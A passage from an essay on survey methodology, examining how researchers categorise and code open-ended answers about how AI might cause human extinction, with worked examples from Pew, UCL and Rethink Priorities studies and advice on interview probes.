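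An option for unstated intentions would solve much of this. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in other publications, has a similar option. Its coders record who causes a risk (a human, an AI or other) separately from whether it is intentional, unintentional or other. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, an earlier taxonomy of AI's risks to society, also asked whose actions lead to a risk and whether they are deliberate. In the repository, 17% of the entries on risks from several AI systems interacting are "other" on both counts. If experts' written descriptions can be this hard to classify, one-line survey answers surely need the option too.

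All seven answers fit Hendrycks and colleagues' categories, but a label can add a cause that the respondent didn't give. Three of the answers, about nuclear war, starvation and lost skills, can go under "AI race", though none of them mentions competition. Hendrycks and colleagues put mass unemployment and dependence on AI there because they think competition would drive both. The respondents may not share that theory. A newspaper that reported "four in ten fear an AI race" from such answers would be wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives mass unemployment and enfeeblement (the loss of human skills and independence) their own headings, separate from race dynamics, so a coder could file the answers about starvation and lost skills under those headings without assuming anything about competition.

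The virus answer shows a bigger gap, which is that the categories don't record how people are killed. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss biological weapons mainly under malicious use, but they also mention armies that automate weapons research and leak a pathogen, which falls under the AI race, and rogue AIs that design their own weapons. Biological weapons are therefore spread over three of the four categories, and the totals wouldn't show how many answers mentioned them. Critch and Tsimerman's five categories have the same problem, since the company with the pathogens would count as an institution and a lone terrorist with the same pathogens as an individual.

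*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) used the four causes as answer options in a survey of 241 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each model had to choose one as the most likely primary cause of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no "other" option. Rogue AI got 88% of the answers, the AI race 10%, organizational risks 1% and malicious use almost none. Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, so they are no guide to public opinion. They do illustrate how little the categories reveal about mechanisms, since the 88% could include an AI that spreads a virus, an AI that launches missiles and an AI that leaves everyone alive but powerless. Kauk also had each model write a short explanation, and coding those for means would be more informative.

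Both taxonomies would work better as one column for starters and reasons, next to a separate column for means. Even then, a coder should be able to enter more than one starter. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a chain in which competition leads a company to spend less on security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. If a respondent wrote "companies rush it, it leaks, some nutter makes a plague", a coder using Critch and Tsimerman's scheme would record only the person who makes the plague. With separate columns, the coder could also record the company, the leak and the plague.

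## How category boundaries decide the results

Most survey teams write their own coding scheme instead of borrowing one from experts. The choices they make in writing it affect the percentages they publish, even if every coder follows the rules perfectly.

A team can develop its categories by reading a batch of answers and grouping similar ones, or it can fix them in advance from a theory of what matters. Grouping produces categories that fit what people wrote, but they tend to follow the respondents' vocabulary, so "it takes over" and "we can't stop it" may end up in separate categories only because the words differ. A list fixed in advance can include things that nobody mentions. If it has a category for famine and the count is zero, readers learn that no one wrote about famine, whereas a team that started from the answers would never have created that category. A theory can also lead coders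 to put answers in categories where they don't belong, as Critch and Tsimerman's does with "it gets smarter than us". Many teams mix the two methods, as Rethink Priorities did when it used a pilot survey, earlier research and the new answers in its British study.

The team also has to decide how many codes an answer can have. Suppose someone writes "companies rush it, then it takes over and we all lose our jobs". With one code per answer, the coder needs a rule for choosing. Coding the first thing mentioned puts this answer under companies, and coding the most serious thing puts it under takeover. If coders can enter several codes, they keep everything, but the percentages add up to more than 100 and readers can no longer simply add two categories together. The share of people who mention A or B is

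share(A or B) = share(A) + share(B) − share(A and B)

and published results often leave out the last term. If 10% mention A and 8% mention B, the share who mention at least one of them could be anything from 10% to 18%.

Rankings depend heavily on how wide the categories are. If a team divides one theme into five narrow categories, each may rank near the bottom of the list, while a smaller theme left whole ranks near the top. Wide categories can group people who mean quite different things under a label that fits only some of them.

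Answers that fit no category go into "other", which can become one of the largest categories. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots came first with 29% and "other" second with 16%, twice the share for robots and science fiction. Yet Pew had separate categories for driverless cars and AI agents, which each rounded to zero. The 16% may consist of hundreds of one-off answers, or it may include a theme bigger than several of the listed categories. In a survey about extinction, an unusual mechanism would end up in "other", so it's worth rereading those answers at the end and creating a category for any theme that has reached, say, 1%.

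Pew, a team at University College London (UCL) and Rethink Priorities have all coded answers to questions asking people the reasons for their views on AI. Their results don't show how people think AI would kill everyone, but all three published enough of their coding schemes for a reader to redraw some category boundaries and see the effect on the headline figures.

### What Pew counted as "control"

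In June 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 US adults for Pew. 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew gave half of the sample a follow-up question asking for the main reason for a high rating, and 1,515 people qualified for it. The full list of codes, which Pew Research Center (2025) published with the questions, shows what the main categories contain:

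| Category | Share | Narrower codes inside it |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | Dependence, laziness or thinking less 22%; harm to education and art 4%; making us less human 3%; loss of social connection 2%; harm to creativity 1% |
| Less accurate information | 18% | Hard to tell what is real 11%; misinformation 6%; AI mistakes 3% |
| Human control of AI | 17% | AI taking over 9%; no control over AI 8% |
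| People using AI for bad purposes | 11% | None |
| Job loss | 9% | None |

A journalist who saw only the 17% could easily report it as fear of an AI takeover. The answer that Kennedy and colleagues chose to illustrate the category shows why that would be wrong. A man in his sixties wrote, "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." He was worried that technology would outpace laws and policies, and he didn't suggest that AI would seize power. But it would also be wrong to conclude that the category has nothing to do with takeover, because Pew coded about half of it that way. The best available figure for fear of takeover is therefore 9% of the people who rated the risks as high, or about 5% of all adults. (Pew didn't ask the rest for their reasons for seeing high risks, since they hadn't said they saw any.)

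It is reasonable to combine "AI taking over" with "no control over AI", since both are about control. A coder more interested in who is to blame might have combined "no control over AI" with distrust of technology companies, since respondents in both groups blame people and institutions. "AI taking over" would then be a separate category at 9%, level with job loss and behind bad uses, instead of part of the third-largest category.

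An answer could receive several codes, which also affects the totals in the table. The codes in the first row add up to 32%, but the category has only 27%, because someone who mentioned both laziness and loneliness counts once in the category total. All the categories, including non-answers, add up to about 129%, even though Pew asked for a single main reason.

Some of the quoted answers could have gone in other categories. One man worried that criminals would use AI to fake people's voices and faces. Kennedy and colleagues quote him under bad uses, but his answer would fit equally well under difficulty telling what is real, a code that explicitly includes deepfakes. His answer may be in both categories. Under eroded abilities, they quote a teacher who listed curiosity and critical thinking among the traits that "AI is slowly taking over from us". A coder who went by keywords would have put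 her answer under "AI taking over", although she was writing about schoolchildren who no longer learn to think.

Pew has no category for extinction. It might have coded an answer such as "it will wipe us out" as "AI taking over", "concerns about safety" (2%) or "other" (6%). Pew listed themes as small as 1% separately, so either very few people wrote about extinction or the coders treated it as a kind of takeover. We can't tell which from the published figures, so the survey isn't evidence that Americans rarely think of extinction. The "AI taking over" category also doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

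Counting non-answers in the total also lowers the other shares. Pew includes both the 16% of these respondents who gave no answer and the 4% who wrote something unclear. Leaving out those who gave no answer would have raised the share for control from 17% to 20%, and the share for takeover from 9% to about 11%.

### Where existential risk begins for AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. The UCL team left out blank answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 respondents answered. The team coded 3.4% of the answers as "existential risk", and the paper's abstract reports that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks". Malicious use was the largest category (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and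 jobs (7.1%).

The team took its categories from the answers, after trying automated coding and finding it unhelpful. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team then discussed and refined these into 51 for the full set, including one for answers that missed the question and one for answers that fit no other category. Each answer could have up to three codes. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, writing as the main coder, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Karanam also writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group, the 4.0% coded as "alignment and control", worried about controlling future AI or aligning it (getting it to pursue what humans want it to).

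The line between existential risk and alignment and control is hard to draw. O'Donovan and colleagues define existential risk as fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm", which covers disasters that leave most people alive. An answer like "we lose control of it" would presumably be coded under alignment and control, even if the respondent expected everyone to die as a result. The 3.4% coded under existential risk may therefore include people who weren't thinking of extinction and leave out people who were.

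The next table adds other, similar categories one at a time, with an example answer from the paper for each. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most things a person can, but the survey didn't define it.

| Category added | An answer in it | Running total, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" | 3.4% |
| Alignment and control | Using AI for more and more important decisions "without knowing that is aligned with our interests" | 7.4% |
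| Disempowerment | "Eventual disempowerment of humans as the agency, capability, and generality of AI systems increases" | 8.4% |
| Advanced AI | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." | 10.4% |
| Safety | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." | 12.0% |

These totals are maximums because some answers have more than one of the codes. The paper's four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them. If the codes in the table overlap to a similar degree, the true total for all five is about 11%.

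A total of 11% would put worry about advanced AI level with malicious use at the top of the list. I also wouldn't trust a newspaper headline saying that AI researchers' greatest fear is advanced AI. The last two categories are too loose, since someone who finds AGI "interesting" hasn't expressed a fear of anything in particular. Merging the categories in one theme but not in others is also unfair. Malicious use and misuse together come to as much as 20.5%, and they are at least as hard to separate. The paper defines misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but its example is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds malicious. Karanam found that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case, so there was often little basis for separating the two categories.

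O'Donovan and colleagues also merged categories, grouping the four about use into a cluster of nearly 25%, but their headline figure of 3% covers existential risk alone. If they had combined existential risk with alignment and control, the figure would have been between 4% and 7%, still far below the cluster about use. However the categories are grouped, most of these researchers put some other worry first, and that finding is much more secure than the 3% figure.

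The 3% figure describes experts, mostly at universities, and not the public. Researchers also had to name one thing, so their answers show what concerns them most, not everything they believe AI could do. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might still write "misinformation", because it is happening now. The other 97% may include many such people. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of the same sample agreed that AGI is inevitable, and people who expect very powerful AI can still worry most about something else.

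Some fears of extinction may also be under headings that seem unrelated. A researcher who worried that terrorists would use AI to create a pandemic would probably be under malicious use, and one who feared that competing countries would start a war might be under geopolitics (0.2%). The UCL team coded the topic of each worry but not how bad the outcome would be, so an answer about online scams and an answer about the death of everyone can have the same code. A separate code for severity would have told us more about extinction than any change to the 51 categories.

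### How the wording of a statement filled a category

Boundaries can also depend on the text that respondents are reacting to. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans on Prolific whether they agreed with the statement and why, then coded the explanations of the 342 who disagreed (*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 2023).

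The most common theme, at 36%, was that other priorities mattered more. "Not extinction" (AI wouldn't cause extinction) followed at 23.4%, and "not yet" (AI isn't a threat so far) at 21.6%. "Control" (humans would stay in charge of AI) and the benefits of AI were each at 8.8%, and "not capable" (AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or independence to do harm) was at 5%.

These percentages are shares of the people who disagreed, so the 23.4% comes to about 80 people, or 7% of everyone in the survey. More than 7% of the sample may have doubted that AI could cause extinction, because some people may have doubted it but given another reason, and the researchers didn't code the answers of people who agreed or were neutral.

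The wording of the CAIS statement partly explains the size of the top category, "other priorities". Many comments in this category mention the two risks that CAIS named. One reads, in full, "It's not nuclear war bad", and another respondent found it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war". These people objected to the comparison, but they might still think that the risk from AI deserves a lot of attention, and Rethink Priorities notes that they might support action to reduce it. If the statement had ended at "global priority", they would have had no comparison to reject, and some might have agreed or given a different reason for disagreeing.

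The category wouldn't have disappeared, though. The word "priority" prompts people to weigh one problem against another whatever the examples are, and many respondents brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Rethink Priorities didn't count objections to the comparison separately from appeals to a problem of the respondent's own choosing, so we can't tell how much of the 36% came from the wording. Separate counts would have given a rough idea. They would also have helped explain an age gap. Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Rethink Priorities suggests this makes sense because many of the answers were about climate change and similar causes. If so, the gap should appear mainly among people who brought up their own causes, and be small among those who only said that nuclear war was worse.

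Rethink Priorities coded only what people stated explicitly, so it never inferred a cause of death that a respondent hadn't given. It also didn't count "AI is nothing to worry about" as "not extinction", although whoever wrote that presumably doesn't expect AI to kill everyone. The 23.4% coded as "not extinction" is therefore a minimum for the share of these respondents who rejected the idea of extinction.

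A team that started from theory might have created one broad category for everyone who thought AI couldn't or wouldn't wipe out humanity. It would include "not extinction", "control" and "not capable", along with the 2.9% who dismissed the danger as science fiction and the two people who said that AI has no body. Depending on how much these themes overlap, the category would cover between 27% and 39% of the answers, so it might well replace "other priorities" as the largest. The same 342 answers could then support the conclusion that people reject the statement because they don't believe it, rather than because they have more pressing concerns.

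The case for keeping "not yet" separate from "not capable" is stronger, even though the answers look alike. One person in the "not yet" category complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take dictation. A person in the "not capable" category argued that AI had no reason to take over because it doesn't experience emotion. Better software would fix the problem with Siri, but it might not persuade someone who thinks a machine without feelings can't be dangerous. If Rethink Priorities repeated the survey now, "not yet" might be much smaller and "not capable" unchanged, and merging the categories would hide that difference.

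Even identical labels can mislead anyone who compares the three studies. The 17% Pew coded under control fear that humans don't have control of AI or will lose it. The 4.0% UCL coded under alignment and control are also worried. But the 8.8% Rethink Priorities coded under control feel safe because, as one of them put it, "AI will always rely on humans."

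## How many answers give no mechanism, and why

As of early December 2026, no published survey appears to have asked the public how AI would cause human extinction and then reported the answers by category. So nobody knows what share of people would give no mechanism, that is, would name nothing that could kill people, such as a weapon or a disease. This gap is odd because people often ask "but how?", the question Critch and Tsimerman set out to answer.

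The polls from the second half of 2026 don't show how many answers give no mechanism. Politico and the Quinnipiac University Poll asked closed questions about the size of the risk or people's concern about it, and the Existential Risk Observatory asked about causes of extinction. Answers to a question about causes can't be used to estimate how many people have no mechanism in mind. The British study by Rethink Priorities (2024), for example, asked for a list of likely causes, so people who wrote only "AI" or "robots" had answered the question fully and may still have had a mechanism in mind.

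In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 American adults, in conversations of up to 12 questions, what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. YouGov filed part of what 20% of them said under "long term existential risk". These people came back to the theme almost six times each on average, so many of them must have written more than a line about it. That makes the interviews a more promising source of mechanisms, but the theme also covers AI changing who holds power and AI being used as a weapon, which can happen without human extinction. In the one quotation YouGov printed for the theme, a participant predicts that AI will affect society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, which isn't a mechanism and may not even be a fear. The participants had also chosen to chat with an AI interviewer, and YouGov warns that they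 don't represent the country.

### Four kinds of answer that name no mechanism

Once someone runs the survey, the answers that don't say how people would die will be of several different kinds. It would be a mistake to count them all as ignorance.

Some will be non-answers, such as blanks, "idk", jokes and random letters. "Don't know" is less simple than it looks, because it may come from someone who has never thought about the subject or from someone who has thought about it a lot. "Nobody can know that" is a claim about the question, and deserves its own code. (Answers that people paste from a chatbot cause the opposite problem, since they may contain a mechanism the respondent never thought of.)

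Denials are answers like "it couldn't, you'd just unplug it". People give them even when the question doesn't offer that option. When Quinnipiac asked whether human misuse or AI agents worried people more, 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. A text box makes it much easier to reject the premise. The coder needs to distinguish "it can't happen" from "it probably won't", because someone who expects a nuclear war to come first hasn't denied that AI could cause extinction. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023), a Public First poll of 2,003 British adults, followed up with people who thought extinction from AI was highly unlikely. Only 12% of them said that advanced AI wouldn't be developed in the next hundred years, while 61% said that something else was more likely to destroy civilization.

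Of the four kinds of answer that give no mechanism, only bare assertions, such as "it would wipe us out", help much in understanding how people who think AI could cause human extinction imagine it happening, and what they show is disputed.

The rest answer a different question, such as when extinction might happen ("in about 20 years") or why the person is worried ("because the companies only want money"). Coders can also create such answers by forgetting what the survey asked. Dupont and colleagues asked people to describe their feelings about the development of AI, and one wrote, "It is inevitable." In a spreadsheet of answers about extinction, that would look like a prediction that extinction is inevitable.

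Partial pathways, such as "we forget how to do anything", also lack a mechanism but need a separate count.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Suppose that 1,000 people answer the how question, giving 100 non-answers, 150 denials, 500 bare assertions and 250 answers with a mechanism. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out partial pathways and answers to a different question.

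| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism, among all replies | (100 + 150 + 500) / 1,000 | 75% |
| No mechanism, leaving out non-answers | (150 + 500) / 900 | 72% |
| No mechanism, among those who accept the possibility | 500 / 750 | 67% |
| Bare assertions, among all replies | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |

All four figures are correct. A journalist could describe the same 1,000 replies by writing that three quarters of people have no idea how AI would kill us, or that half don't say how. The first version is unfair to the 150 people who think AI couldn't kill us, because they have no mechanism to give. It also counts the 100 people who skipped the question or joked about it as having no idea. For a study of how people who believe AI could cause extinction imagine it happening, 67% is the most useful figure, as long as the researchers print the counts next to it.

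Coding mistakes also change the result. If 100 of the 500 bare assertions turn out to be complaints about lost jobs or greedy companies, they answer a different question. Without them, 400 of the 650 respondents who accept the possibility, or 62%, give no mechanism.

The survey's design can also change the denominator. In its April 2023 poll on threats to humanity, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about AI ending the human race only if they hadn't already called this "impossible". The aim was to avoid forcing people to assume that AI could end humanity. If a survey asking how AI could cause extinction used the same filter, and it screened out all 150 deniers, 850 people would see the text box. The share of all replies without a mechanism would fall from 75% to 71%, even though nobody's view had changed.

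Dupont and colleagues' report gives two figures for the share of people who saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from AI within a century. The figure is 21% in the summary and 27% in the main text, because the second leaves out people who expressed no opinion. Dividing the first by the second suggests that about 22% of the sample expressed no opinion, slightly more than the 21% who saw at least a 10% chance.

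### The case that there is no real belief behind a bare assertion

A sceptic might say that careful categorisation misses the point, because people who seriously expected AI to kill everyone would have some idea how and would write it down if a survey asked. On this view, someone who writes only "it would wipe us out" has no idea how it would happen and doesn't seriously expect it. If they tick "likely" in an ordinary poll, they are expressing a general unease about technology or just want to finish the survey.

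The polling gives this argument some support. In the survey by The Argument (2026), most of the voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction did not include AI in their two most important issues. Someone who sincerely believed that everyone will die would probably care more about that than about the price of groceries.

But the argument holds only if people write down the mechanisms they have in mind, and if nobody can really believe in an outcome without knowing how it would come about. There are good reasons to doubt both claims.

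### What people know but don't write down

Describing how AI could cause human extinction takes more thought and typing than ticking "likely", and most people who take web surveys want to finish quickly. In Pew Research Center's American web panel, typically only 1% or 2% of members skip a closed question, but an average of about 18% skip an open-ended one, and on some open-ended questions more than half do. Women, younger adults, Black and Hispanic adults, and people with less formal education skip more often than others. If these groups also write shorter answers when they do respond, which seems likely, they would name fewer mechanisms, and an analyst could mistake their lower willingness to type for a poorer understanding of the risk.

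The design of the survey page can also affect how well people answer. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2009) ran experiments in three web surveys of students at Washington State University, varying the size of the answer box and the introduction to the question. A bigger box made little difference to students who responded early, but it substantially improved the answers of those who responded late. An introduction that drew attention to the length and quality of answers helped both groups. The bigger box presumably drew out more of what students already knew. Someone who gets a one-line box for the how question may reasonably conclude that the researcher wants only a few words, and write "it takes over".

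Experts leave out mechanisms too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a researcher who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment and joined its board in September 2026. He expects that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, they will permanently lose control of it. "If that happens then most people could die," he wrote. Loss of control isn't a mechanism, so a coder would have to code this as a bare assertion. Yet Christiano published an essay in 2019, *What failure looks like*, about how people might lose control of AI. His short statement is a poor measure of how much he has thought about the question, and the same may be true of a stranger's survey answer.

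A few people have a specific scenario in mind but don't describe it because they worry that doing so could help someone carry it out. This is a known concern among people who write about AI risk, but it must be rare in a general sample. More people probably give no mechanism because they dislike the subject, since answering means picturing the death of everyone they know.

A missing mechanism is weak evidence that the person has none in mind. Some people who wrote "it would wipe us out" may have left out a detailed story about, say, engineered viruses, but it would be surprising if most had. A follow-up question would help separate people who had a mechanism in mind from those who didn't.

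### Opinions that people make up on the spot

The sceptic can also appeal to a long line of research suggesting that people answer survey questions about things on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical political issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Suppose that a share *s* of people have a fixed opinion and the rest toss a coin each time. The share who take the same side twice is then

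*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.65

which gives *s* = 0.3, so only three people in ten would have a real opinion.

Converse checked whether gradual changes of mind could have produced the same figure. People's 1956 answers on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. Gradual change should have made the prediction worse over the longer period. Converse called the answers of people without a real opinion "non-attitudes". Christopher Achen (1975) objected that much of the inconsistency came from vague questions, to which a person with a steady opinion might give different answers on different days. "Will AI destroy humanity?" is at least as vague as the questions Converse used.

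Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law that did not exist, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. When the interviewer began by asking whether they had an opinion, the share fell to around one in ten or less.

Answers about AI and extinction can be unstable in a similar way. In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll that covered the next 10 and 50 years, an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely" when asked about the risk. When its next survey asked for a percentage chance by 2100, the median was 15%, so half the public gave that figure or a higher one. The longer period explains some of the difference, but it's unlikely to explain all of it. Many people probably had no figure in mind until the survey asked for one.

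This research is a good reason to distrust a ticked "likely", but not to single out the people who wrote bare assertions. Someone who can give an opinion about an imaginary law can just as easily write "nukes" in a text box, perhaps remembering a film they saw years ago, and coders would then count the answer as giving a mechanism.

A survey could test whether people who name a mechanism hold firmer beliefs. Researchers would ask people how likely AI is to cause human extinction and how it could happen, then ask the same people about the likelihood again a few months later. If those who named a mechanism gave much the same likelihood both times, and those who wrote bare assertions didn't, that would lend some support to the sceptic's view. If both groups changed their answers equally often, naming a mechanism would be little evidence of whether a belief was real.

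### Believing something without being able to explain it

Everyday life gives evidence against the sceptic's other claim, that real belief requires knowing how. In the first study of *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 Yale graduate students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it repeatedly in later studies with other participants.

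A how question could easily have the same effect. Someone might tick "likely" feeling that they know what would happen, then find that they can't explain it and write "it takes over". The students who couldn't explain how a toilet flushes still believed that it does, and this respondent may likewise have been sincere in ticking "likely".

Rozenblit and Keil also found that people greatly overestimated how well they could explain devices, but judged fairly accurately how well they could retell the plots of films. Respondents whose idea of AI comes from the *Terminator* films may therefore find it easier to say how AI could cause extinction than people who have formed a general worry from the news. If so, the respondents who gave mechanisms wouldn't necessarily be the ones who had thought hardest.

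The comparison with toilets is weak because everyone has seen a toilet flush, but nobody has seen AI cause an extinction. Belief that it could happen has to rest on something other than experience, possibly a plausible mechanism. A better comparison is with opinions about policies whose results people haven't seen, which Fernbach and colleagues (2013) studied in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. In their first experiment, 198 Americans gave their positions on policies such as a national flat tax and sanctions on Iran, and rated how well they understood them. After trying to explain in detail how the policies would work, they rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. In a second experiment, people who only listed reasons for their position didn't become more moderate.

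This result hasn't held up well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second and third experiments in three preregistered studies with 306, 405 and 343 participants. Trying to explain a policy again made people think they understood it less well, but it had no significant effect on how extreme their positions were. The original result would help the sceptic if it also held for AI, because it would mean that many strong opinions depend on an imagined understanding and weaken when people lose it. The later studies count against the idea that people drop an opinion when they find they can't explain it.

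Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI and extinction, and it would be cheap to run. Two randomly assigned groups would rate the likelihood of extinction twice, with one group answering the how question between ratings and the other answering a reason question. Answering the how question could raise or lower the ratings. Carroll (1978) found that people who had imagined a particular candidate winning the 1976 presidential election then thought that candidate more likely to win, so respondents who succeed in picturing an extinction might raise their estimate.

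Most people also believe many things because they trust someone else to know the details. Patients trust general anesthetics although few could say how they work, and researchers still argue about it. Dupont and colleagues found that 5% of British adults said they weren't familiar with AI, but only 55% said they could explain what it was. Those who were familiar with AI but couldn't explain it were still right to believe that it exists.

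Respondents who rely on experts about extinction may not get a mechanism from them either, even if they read carefully. The Center for AI Safety's statement, which has probably done more than any other to spread the idea, doesn't explain how people would die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines several possible pathways but doesn't propose one detailed account. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 researchers supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios". "Other" had the highest median, at 20%. The researchers' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (completely certain).

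Trust in experts is only a partial defense of answers that give no mechanism. It can explain why someone believes in the danger, but a respondent who writes "it would wipe us out" hasn't mentioned any experts and may never have heard of them. Researchers could find out by asking respondents where they got the idea.

Someone who can't name a mechanism could use the comparison with a beginner facing a chess champion, which is a fair reply to a demand for the exact method. But the beginner has good evidence that a winning move exists, since chess always allows one side to win and champions beat beginners all the time. It is less clear that there is any way for an AI to kill everyone. Vermeer's team at RAND struggled to find one, though a far more capable AI might find one they missed. Someone who makes this comparison therefore doesn't have to give the researcher a mechanism, but does need some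 reason to think one exists. The answer "It gets smarter than us" starts to give such a reason, unlike "it would kill us all".

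## Interviews and follow-up questions

If a survey respondent types "AI will take over", the coder can only enter "no pathway", but an interviewer who hears the same answer can ask a probe, a follow-up question that invites the person to say more. Suppose an interviewer asks the how question, "If AI did cause human extinction, how do you think it would happen?", and a woman answers, "AI will take over."

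The interviewer asks, "How would that happen?" The woman says companies would let AI run the power stations and the water supply because it's cheaper than paying people. When the interviewer asks what would happen then, she thinks for a moment and says the AI might want the electricity for itself, so the pumps would stop. The interviewer asks what would happen after that, and she says people don't last long without water.

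The coder can now record a reason (the AI wants the electricity) and a means (lack of water), and can add companies as a second starter. The reach is still missing, since people who live beside a river might survive. The interviewer had already mentioned people dying out in the question, but the woman brought up the companies, the electricity and the water herself.

Asking "Would it use weapons?" would have been a quicker way to get a mechanism, but a worse one, because the respondent might have said yes out of politeness. The coder would then have recorded weapons in a pathway that didn't involve them.

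| What the person says | Neutral probe | Probe that supplies an answer |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will take over" | "How would that happen?" | "Would it use weapons?" |
| "It'd be running everything" | "What do you mean by everything?" | "Even the nuclear missiles?" |
| "It wouldn't need us" | "What would happen then?" | "So it would get rid of us?" |
| "People would die" | "Can you tell me more about that?" | "From a virus, or from hunger?" |

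"How would people die?" is a borderline case. It doesn't suggest a particular means, and people already know from the original question that everyone dies. But they can infer from it that the interviewer wants a cause of death, and someone who had none in mind may invent one to be helpful. Interviewers should ask it only after they have used the more open probes.

Even neutral probes can lead respondents away from mechanisms. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of probe with 64 people, using a chatbot that asked about stress caused by technology. Descriptive probes ask for details of what happened, idiographic probes for a particular example from the person's life, clarifying probes for what a word means to the person, and explanatory probes for why the person believes something. Idiographic probes don't suit this topic, because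 nobody can give an example of extinction from their own life. An explanatory probe, such as "Why do you believe AI will take over?", asks for reasons rather than how it would happen, and may get the reply that companies only care about money. A clarifying probe, such as "What does 'take over' mean to you?", is much safer.

### The mental models method

The best-known way to organize such interviews is the mental models approach, described in *Risk Communication*, a handbook by Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues for people who write warnings and advice about hazards. A mental model is a person's own picture of how something works. Oregon Sea Grant's *Mental Models Interviewing* compares it to a model airplane kit. The interviewer wants to know which pieces people think are in the box and how they fit them together.

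Applied to AI and extinction, the method would go like this:

1. **Experts draw a diagram of causes.** In this influence diagram, arrows run from each factor to the ones it affects. One chain might run from competition between companies to rushed testing, then to an AI with a harmful goal, an engineered virus and mass death. The people who give interviews never see the diagram.
2. **The interviewer asks a very open first question**, such as "Tell me what you think AI will mean for humanity." Even the how question would be too narrow here, because it introduces extinction.
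3. **The interviewer asks neutral probes about whatever the person raises**, in the person's own words, until there is nothing more to add.
4. **Only then does the interviewer bring up topics from the diagram** that the person hasn't mentioned, such as weapons or disease.
5. **Coders compare each transcript with the diagram.** They mark the factors and arrows that the person described, and add any that the experts left out.
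6. **A larger sample answers a questionnaire** based on the interviews, which gives an estimate of how common each belief is.

Bostrom, Morgan, Fischhoff and Read used such interviews in *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (1994). People tended to confuse global warming with damage to the ozone layer, and many blamed aerosol spray cans for the warming. In a companion study, well-educated people showed the same confusion on a questionnaire. A poll about concern would have missed it, because someone who blames spray cans for global warming can be as concerned as a climate scientist.

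Climate scientists agreed that spray cans weren't the main cause of warming, so the interviewers could call that belief a mistake. Experts don't agree on how AI might cause extinction, or whether it could, so researchers can use the experts' diagram as a checklist of topics but not to judge whether answers are correct.

### Mentions before and after prompting

Suppose researchers interview 30 people in this way, and 3 of them mention disease in their first answer. Another 5 mention it after neutral probes, and 14 more agree that AI might use a disease when the interviewer raises the subject at the end. A report that "22 of 30 people expect AI to use a disease" would hide that most of them heard the idea from the interviewer. Only the first 3 are comparable with answers in a text box. The 8 who mentioned disease before the interviewer did are the best measure of how many people had it in mind,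 and the total of 22 measures how many find it believable. A coder needs a separate column for each stage, because nobody can work out the separate counts from the total.

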